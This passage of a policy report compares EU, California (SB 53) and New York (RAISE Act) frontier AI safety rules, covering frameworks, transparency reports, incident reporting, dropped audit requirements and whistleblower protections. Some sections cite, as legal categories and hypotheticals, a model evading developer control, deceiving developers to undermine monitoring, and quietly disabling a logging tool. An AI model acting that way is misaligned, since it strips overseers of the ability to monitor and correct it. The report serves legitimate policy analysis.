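EU legislators have since delayed other parts of the AI Act, but the duties behind the code have stayed on schedule. The separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as recruitment or medical devices, start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

In September 2026 the Commission still presented the July 2025 text as the current code. The AI Office has committed to reviewing it at least every two years. Until then, most changes are likely to come through guidance and supervision, much of which takes place in private. According to an AI Office document described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and would use its formal powers when discussions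 proved insufficient.

Some of the people who pressed for a stronger code think this is not enough. In November 2026 Pour Demain joined The Future Society, CeSIA and others in an open letter to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their complaint that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used and what its evaluations found. The code's text largely supports their description. The AI Office receives a lot of material, but the developer selects the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether an exemption applies.

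The AI Office is now considering a more intrusive kind of outside check. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announces a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. They might see models the company uses only internally, training data, incident records and logs of how staff use the models. This would give them access to some of what a compliance auditor would want to see, and it could fill the gap that the Model Report leaves for unreleased models. The Office has asked for proposals on how long evaluators should stay, who should assess their qualifications, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact the evaluators' publications.

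## California's SB 53, signed in September 2025: public documents, confidential summaries and no audit

SB 53 is a short statute that relies largely on public documents. Its main duties are in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of California's Business and Professions Code. The text that AGORA reproduces neither forbids developers from releasing a dangerous model nor sets a minimum level of safety for models. The legislators acknowledged this in their findings, writing that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

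Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which combines an amount of harm with a list of causes. The harm is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of the model, must contribute materially to the harm. The model must also do one of three things:

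- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers can leave out risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. They can also leave out risks from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software if their own model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

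The bill's coverage of cyberattacks narrowed during drafting. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The signed law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in a hospital group's network and write the attack code, with a gang member approving each step. Even if the damage exceeded $1 billion, the developer could still reasonably argue that this risk falls outside the definition. The text of 8 July also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have let officials add up the losses from a series of linked attacks. The final law counts the harm from each incident separately.

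The casualty figure, by contrast, fell from 100 people to 50. The committee's amendments already included this change in July, although the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, dated it to 5 September in its report on the signing.

### The ten matters in a framework

A large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with a framework, and publish it conspicuously on its website. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters.

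| Matter | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry best practice | Which ones to adopt, and how closely to follow them |
| Thresholds for recognising a model that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where to set them, and which tests to run |
| Safeguards that respond to the results of those tests | Which safeguards to use, and how strong to make them |
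| Review of the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who reviews them, and what finding would stop the release |
| Third parties who assess risks and safeguards | Whether to use any, whom to choose, and what access to give them |
| Updates to the framework | What prompts an update, and how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report |
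| Security of unreleased model weights against outsiders and staff | The level of protection |
| Critical safety incidents | How to look for them, and how to respond |
| Internal governance to make sure that staff follow the framework | Who is responsible, and what powers they have |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight | When to assess it, and how to manage it |

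The verb "approaches" leaves most of the substance to the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a second hearing on 11 September, stated that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. Two companies could set different thresholds for help with biological weapons and both would comply. Legislators had removed the July text's requirements that the description be "in specific detail" and include how far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments.

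The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a company could not comply by announcing that it had no procedures.

On outside assessment, SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties. The committee's September analysis likewise describes this as disclosing whether third parties are involved. On that reading, a company that uses no outside assessors can comply by saying so. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the requirement when it says that frameworks must "include independent assessments".

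### Holding a company to its own framework

Large developers must comply with their own frameworks. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps some resignations. Now the Attorney General can sue it and seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The July version of the bill required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September text, shows that legislators later added an explicit duty to comply.

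This gives a company a reason to write its framework vaguely. If it promises that outside virologists will test every new model for 20 days, the Attorney General can ask for the dates, whereas almost anything it does will satisfy a promise of "appropriate expert input". Publication discourages vagueness somewhat, because journalists and researchers can compare frameworks and point out which ones commit the company to very little, but a vague framework can still be lawful.

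A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may end without any change. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It does not need anyone's approval, and it can weaken the framework as well as strengthen it. A company could relax a threshold on Monday, release a model under it on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. A careful reader might notice that the model's transparency report does not match the old framework, and critics can dispute the justification once it is published.

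### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report has seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
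- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Readers learn little about severe risks from these disclosures. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took for that model to follow their framework.

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish it at launch. In that case, outside experts read about the risks only once customers have the model. Officials get no earlier copy, and the law provides no waiting period for objections.

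Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company can therefore give testers access before it publishes a report, but it must publish one before it sells early access to even a few customers. A model that stays inside the company does not need a report. The developer also has some control over when a revised model needs a new report, because its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

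A developer can avoid duplicate paperwork by including the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, the technical account that leading companies already publish when they release a model. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained that such documents varied widely in depth, which could make some models look safer than others merely because their developers had written more. SB 53 gives large developers a common list of topics but sets no minimum for how much a "summary" must contain, so two paragraphs on biological weapons might satisfy the law as well as 20 pages would.

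The July text asked for much more. A developer would have had to publish:

- the results of its risk assessments, and why the evidence supported them
- whether the model had reached any of its thresholds, and what the company did about it
- the reasoning behind the decision to release the model, and the limits of the assessments on which the company relied
- how much time and access outside assessors had before release, whether they were independent, and how the company had restricted their work or their freedom to discuss it.

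The bill's earlier disclosure requirements about outside assessors closely followed the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The signed law requires developers to disclose only the "extent" of third-party involvement. A company could report that an outside firm had tested its model for hacking ability without mentioning that the firm had three days and never saw a version without safeguards. The ban on misleading statements might cover an extreme omission, but a reader would have no easy way to discover it.

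### Summaries of internal-use assessments

Transparency reports do not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The committee considered this gap important because the most serious risks might emerge well before a release, for example if a model learned to get round the company's oversight while writing its code. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the secure portal where companies submit these summaries and where companies and the public can report incidents.

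The phrase "any assessment" means that a developer must summarise the assessments it has made, but no separate provision requires it to make one. That obligation can come only from the developer's own framework, which must describe its approach to internal-use risk and which it must then follow. A developer that commits to quarterly assessments has to carry them out and send summaries, while one that commits to an assessment only when a model reaches a very high threshold might have nothing to send for a year.

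If a quarter passes without a summary, Cal OES cannot easily tell whether the company had no assessment to make or skipped one that its framework required. Officials can check the published framework, but it may be too vague to settle the question. These sections of the code give Cal OES no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary or to approve the schedule.

The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments on their websites, on a schedule stated in days. Later amendments required only confidential summaries. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still objected. They called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. The law addresses the second concern by requiring Cal OES to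 protect the summaries and limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

As a result, few people will see the internal-use summaries. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision that allows this does not mention the summaries. The annual report that Cal OES must write about incidents does not include them either.

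### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, although the civil penalties apply only to large ones. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
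- a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only one of these that a developer must report before anyone is harmed, but the developer decides whether it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model switched off a logging tool during a long coding job and hid this from the engineers, one company might see an early sign of a model escaping control, while another might see a software fault and report nothing.

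The July text was much broader. It covered theft of model weights even if no one was hurt, loss of control that damaged property, and deception whether or not it showed increased risk. It would also have required a report the first time a model reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This requirement would have given officials early notice of a new danger, and it would have been easy to apply because the developer had defined the threshold itself.

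The change on stolen weights is the hardest to defend. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell Cal OES until somebody was injured or killed. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft itself is dangerous because anyone with full control of the weights can train the safeguards away. The California Report's advice to start with a narrow set of incidents hardly justifies the change, because the theft of a frontier model would be rare and serious. In July 2026, an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tested the definition in practice.

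A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this notice as an addition to the 15-day report, on the grounds that law enforcement can act faster than Cal OES.

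The report can be brief. Cal OES asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The law allows a company to file an amended report when it learns more but does not require it to, whereas the EU code requires follow-up reports. Unlike the code, SB 53 does not instruct companies to search for incidents, although their frameworks must describe how they identify them.

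Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law because the Legislature found that releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity may be difficult to maintain, because an account detailed enough for other developers to learn from might also reveal whose model was involved. When Newsom signed the law, the Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies covered by it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

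Cal OES can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes a letter of 11 August in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom for a wider exemption that would treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators accepted only federal rules as a substitute, and only for incident reports.

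### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The developer decides what to redact, and the Public Press pointed out that, unlike SB 1047, the law gives the government no authority to review those decisions. The five-year rule at least preserves the text in case it becomes evidence in a lawsuit. The trade groups thought even these rules were too demanding and wanted an outright exemption for confidential information, so that companies would not need to justify each redaction.

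SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. The text does not limit the ban to the documents that the law requires, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post as well as to a system card.

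The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company carefully tested a model, found no dangerous ability and turned out to be wrong, the exception would probably protect it. An executive who sincerely believed that a model was safe but had ignored contrary results from the company's own testers would have a weaker defence, because the belief was not reasonable. The July text had no such exception. Adding one makes sense because tests often miss abilities that users later discover, but the Attorney General then has to find out what the company knew at the time.

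### Six weeks with an audit clause

SB 53 contained an audit requirement for about six weeks. Wiener's 8 July text had none. The Assembly's privacy committee added the requirement on 16 July and approved the bill unanimously, despite what Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) called renewed objections from the technology industry. The committee's staff compared developers assessing themselves to students grading their own exams.

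The clause would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol during the previous year, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. The audit team would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. The developer would have had to give the auditors everything it had produced to comply with the law, and any other material they reasonably needed.

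The SB 53 clause called for a narrower compliance audit than SB 1047 did. SB 1047's audit would have covered that bill's own safety duties and produced a redacted public report. Under the SB 53 clause, the developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary exempt from the public records law. The public would have seen at most some anonymised information in an annual report.

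The check for unclear promises would still have been valuable, because companies have an incentive to write frameworks that nobody can prove they have broken. An auditor would have had to list the vague passages every year, but the signed law doesn't require anyone to do so.

The committee chose 2030 because companies and others had warned that AI auditing was too new, with few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. Its staff expected a four-year delay to give the profession time to grow, and argued that governments should encourage useful markets that would not develop by themselves. By the same reasoning, the loss of the clause mattered even though no audit would have taken place before 2030. A fixed date would have given audit firms a reason to hire and train people, and developers a reason to write frameworks that could pass an audit.

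Transformer reported in early September that legislators had removed the clause entirely, and dated the amendments to Friday 29 August. The bill came out of the Assembly's appropriations committee that day, which decides in private which bills go forward. A second round of amendments followed by 5 September, with dozens of changes, including the new limit on reporting stolen weights. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of that version, Cal OES would also receive the incident reports, which the July text had assigned to the Attorney General.

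Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing the audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", which suggests the change was made for the bill's opponents in industry, but the committee did not name any. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener could not recall many details and his staff said they could not answer.

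The newspaper then requested the legislative records. As the San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption. The available evidence shows that industry opposition led to the cut, but not which company or official asked for it.

Anthropic publicly supported the slimmer bill. The committee quoted a letter in which the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The letter also argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

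The privacy committee heard SB 53 again on 11 September because members had substantially amended it since July, as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee passed the bill 12 to 1. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly on 12 September and 29 to 8 in the Senate the next day.

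The only remaining requirement on outside checking is that developers disclose it. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to third-party assessment, and its transparency reports must state how far third parties were involved. A developer can lawfully report that none were involved. State legislators took up outside audits again in 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405.

### Whistleblowers

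Transformer pointed out that without an auditor, the Attorney General depends heavily on insiders to learn that a company has ignored its framework. It added that a court in a later negligence case could consult the published documents when deciding what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's disclosure rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

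The July text protected far more people, including contractors, unpaid advisers and board members. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Several early supporters regretted the narrower version. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to be sure of protection.

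SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports of dangers that have not yet caused harm, and of violations of the disclosure rules whether or not they endanger anyone. Some criticism of the law therefore goes too far, such as the Public Press's claim that, apart from predicted catastrophes, it protects employees only after a safety problem has caused injury or death. Employees whom these protections don't cover can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report that a company has broken SB 53. An employee might even be protected for warning the Attorney General about badly secured model weights after a theft that the company had no duty to report.

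The loss of protection for contractors is more serious, because developers often hire outsiders to test their models. The committee's September analysis noted that the law does not protect third parties such as auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The July text would also have banned contracts that stopped such firms from giving the Attorney General evidence of a catastrophic risk, but the signed law has no equivalent ban.

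## New York's RAISE Act, rewritten between June 2025 and March 2026

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill three months before California's did, and the New York bill was originally much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it as the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Assembly version dates from 5 March 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, and the Senate version from 27 March. Over the following year, lawmakers removed the bill's audit requirement, then its ban on releasing dangerous models, and adopted most of California's wording.

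| Version | Officials' access to the full safety document | Annual outside audit | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Protection for employees who report dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 27 March 2025 | On request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First amended text, 3 June 2025 | On request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second amended text, 9 June 2025 (passed 12 June, signed 19 December) | On request | No | Yes | No |
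| Final law, signed 27 March 2026 | No express right | No | No | No |

### The bill of March 2025

The New York State Senate's first text, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It addressed "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime with little human involvement.

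Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full text on request. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. The developer would also have had to put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

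The bill prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included using a model inside the company, except where this was reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate models or to comply with the law. A company could therefore have broken the ban by using a dangerous model for internal work such as accounting, even if it never released the model to customers.

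The audit clause largely repeated SB 1047's, requiring an independent compliance audit every year and a redacted public report. The duty would have begun when the law took effect, 90 days after the governor's signature, whereas the audit clause that California's legislators briefly added to SB 53 gave developers until 2030. The bill required auditors to follow "best practices" but did not assign an agency to define them, so the first audits would probably have varied widely.

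The bill would have let employees warn the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm even if their employer was complying with the law. It counted contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as employees for this purpose.

### What legislators cut before the vote

Legislators amended the bill twice in the ten days before they passed it. The State Senate text of 3 June kept the audits, the ban and the employee protections. It directed the documents to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and replaced fines based on a developer's computing costs with fines capped at fixed amounts.

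The second amended text, which the New York State Senate (2025) printed under the same title on 9 June, contained no audit clause and no section on employees. Both houses passed it on 12 June, according to Open States, a site that tracks state bills. The audit duty was therefore removed between 3 and 9 June 2025, six months before the governor signed the act. The record does not show who asked for the amendments.

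The same amendment dropped the requirement that a protocol be specific enough for a third party to see whether the company had followed it. The protocol only had to "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the law. Legislators also narrowed a developer's responsibility for harm that somebody else inflicted with its model. The March text had counted such harm if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely. The June text counted it only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

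The June text kept the ban on unreasonably risky deployments, and the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order enforcing it as well as a fine. Legislators had not defined an unreasonable risk, so a court might have had to choose between the two sides' experts. Even so, a company would have had to prepare in case it had to defend its decision to release a model, which SB 53 does not require. The June text did not provide for an independent check of that decision before something went wrong.

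### Signed in December on a condition

The legislature did not deliver the bill to Governor Hochul until 9 December. She signed it ten days later, shortly after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In a memorandum quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Legislators had agreed with her to pass a chapter amendment, which in New York is a bill revising a newly signed law. Davis Polk, another law firm, describes its passage as a condition of her approval.

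Governor Hochul signed the June text, so for three months the enacted law differed from the one companies expected to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained that legislators would approve the changes after returning to Albany in January. National Law Review analyzed the agreed version because companies would not have to obey the statute "as literally enacted". The difference can still mislead readers. AGORA's summary, for example, describes a law that prohibits deployments posing risks of critical harm.

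The chapter amendment, S 8828, cleared its second house on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the whole June article and puts a new one in its place. The repeal removes:

- the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models
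- the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place
- the duty to keep test records that others could use to repeat the tests
- officials' right to see the safety protocol without the company's redactions.

Hochul's complaint about specificity had some merit, because the June text did little to explain "unreasonable risk". But the amendment could have defined the term or required a state agency to define it, and did neither.

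The June text was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the 90th day after signature, but Hochul signed the amendment postponing it to 2027 eight days after that date. On a literal reading, New York therefore banned unreasonably dangerous deployments for about a week. Companies had little reason to act on the ban because they had known about its replacement since December.

The rewrite also changed who has to comply. The June text identified large developers by what they had spent on computing power, while the final law uses California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that had spent $150 million training a frontier model but had little revenue would have had every duty under the June text, but has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer under the final law. The change can also bring companies in, because the June text generally excluded models that cost $100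 million or less to train, and that sum buys more computing power as prices fall. The final law also drops a clause that covered distillation, the training of a smaller model on a frontier model's output, when it cost more than $5 million.

### Where the final law departs from California's

The definitions, the framework and the transparency report come from SB 53 almost word for word. Wiley's summary states that New York "uses the same language" for the framework, but the opening lines differ in a way that could matter. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

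California's legislators had removed a similar requirement for detail from SB 53. A sentence about consulting outside experts "where appropriate" might be enough in California, but New York's Attorney General could argue that it is not a detailed description. Companies will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording could also improve disclosure in California.

Unlike SB 53, the final RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protections, though it leaves employees' rights under other laws intact.

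#### Incident reports within 72 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to DFS within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. The reasonable-belief trigger makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. California allows 15 days from discovery.

Suppose engineers learn on Monday morning that a model has escaped their control, shut down equipment at a clinic and injured a patient. If their evidence supports a reasonable belief that this happened, the developer must report it by Thursday morning, even if nobody yet knows how the model escaped. The law has no express rule that the deadline runs from reasonable belief when that comes before a formal determination, but the reasonable-belief test would have little effect if a company could wait for the determination.

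New York's deadline is much shorter than the EU code's ten days for a death, but a day longer than its two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be as brief as California's, and, as in California, the company decides whether to correct it later. DFS will therefore hear about an incident early but may have to ask for an explanation.

The 72-hour deadline had been in the bill since March 2025, but after the rewrite it applies to far fewer events. Under the June text, a developer would have had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, unauthorised use, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law uses California's definition, under which a theft of weights is reportable as such only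 if it has led to death or bodily injury.

#### A schedule that DFS must accept

Every three months, large developers must send DFS a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can request another reasonable schedule, but DFS has to agree to it, whereas in California the company chooses the schedule and tells Cal OES. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine has suggested that clients consider whether to request less frequent summaries. Such a request would at least give DFS a chance to ask how often the company assesses this risk. As in California, no separate provision requires a company to make an assessment.

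DFS can share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The law does not limit the recipients to New York agencies. California's sharing provision does not cover the summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed using an existing platform for financial regulation to share confidential reports securely between states. That could help states without an AI office, though each additional recipient is another place from which a sensitive report could leak.

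The reports remain exempt from New York's public records law. From 1 January 2028, a year later than Cal OES, DFS must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. It can also recommend changes to the law in that report.

### The disclosure statement and the fee

Under the final law's one prohibition on developing and deploying models, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with DFS and has paid its share of the office's costs.

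The statement gives the company's names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so a widely held company may have none to list. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes materially.

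The statement gives officials a named person to contact after an incident, and the ownership details may help them find out who controls a private developer. DFS cannot tell from the statement how dangerous a model is. DFS must also publish a list of the companies that have filed, and SB 53 has no comparable register. If a well-known developer is missing from the list, a journalist can ask the company why it thinks the law does not apply.

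DFS can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, a small sum for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

DFS will also charge large developers for the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. Each will pay a pro rata share, but the statute does not explain how to calculate it. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reports that Hochul's announcement of 21 September 2026 gave no amounts. The fee should make it easier for DFS to hire people who can question a technical report, but because the law covers so few companies, each may watch the office's budget closely.

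### What DFS could add by rule

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law gives Cal OES no broad power to write rules. New York's act lets the DFS office adopt regulations "as needed" to implement it. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The statute's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. Since companies already publish their frameworks, sending them in would be useful mainly if DFS could require the unredacted text, which the June version would have let officials see on request.

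DFS could use this power to restore some of the detail that California's legislators cut from SB 53. For example, it could require companies to publish how long outside testers had with a model, whether they saw a version without safeguards, and whether they were free to publish their findings. It could also require a follow-up report on the cause of an incident, as the EU code does. A rule explaining what "in detail" means for a framework would be even easier to defend, because it would only interpret words already in the statute.

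It is less certain whether DFS could bring back outside checking. Its power over reporting would comfortably cover a rule requiring companies to disclose the findings of any outside assessment, or to state that they had commissioned none. A rule requiring them to hire an auditor could be challenged, because the statute's examples all concern information and legislators removed an audit duty from the bill before passing it. DFS could reply that an auditor's report is a form of reporting that promotes safety, but the company would have the stronger argument.

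The department could also do more checking itself. Kaitlin Asrow, its acting superintendent, said in September that staff were building a process to examine companies' frameworks and emerging risks. Officials could ask about vague promises in a framework. But the RAISE Act does not expressly let DFS inspect a developer's premises, interview its staff or test its models, so officials might have to turn to the Attorney General if the developer answered evasively.

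The office is still small. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that Hochul proposed it in January 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September she named its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former general counsel of the technology company Theta Lake, to lead implementation of the RAISE Act. DFS staff with technology and cybersecurity expertise were already working on it, and the department expected to hire more.

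Hochul said in the same announcement that she was considering further AI safety measures, but proposed no specific rule. DIGIT opened registration in November, ahead of the law's start date. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, EconoTimes reported.

### Harmonised or gutted

Hochul presented the rewrite as good for both companies and the public. In a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, she said that New York and California were "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". The alignment makes compliance easier, because a developer can use the same thresholds to work out whether it is covered and largely the same documents to comply. The remaining differences still create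 extra work, and Wiley regards the result as another unique state standard, mainly because of the 72-hour deadline.

The sponsors celebrated in December too. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they called the signing a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". By May 2026 Gounardes was more critical. In his memorandum for a new bill, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, he wrote that the law "left a significant gap" because nothing existed to verify that companies were following their plans. He added that the Attorney General might lack the resources to investigate every company, and that a company would be tempted to cut corners if it thought its rivals were.

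Critics are right that the rewrite gutted the ban and the list of reportable incidents, but Gounardes's own colleagues had removed the audits before the bill reached Hochul. Critics also overlook that the rewrite added a report on each new model, summaries of internal-use assessments and a specialist office, none of which the June text required. New York gave up a legal limit on the risk a company may take in exchange for more information about those risks. That is a poor exchange if DFS only files what it receives, but DFS can improve it by using its power to ask for more.

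Gounardes's new bill would make large developers hire an independent verifier every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The verifier would also look for unclear passages, unjustified redactions and public statements that conflicted with its findings, and would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing its report. DFS would write accreditation rules by July 2028, and from 2029 companies could use only accredited verifiers. The audit in the March 2025 bill was broader because it would also have checked compliance with the ban on unreasonable risk. Smith Moses lists the new bill and its Assembly companion as still in committee.

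## One developer under all three regimes: coverage, dates and fines

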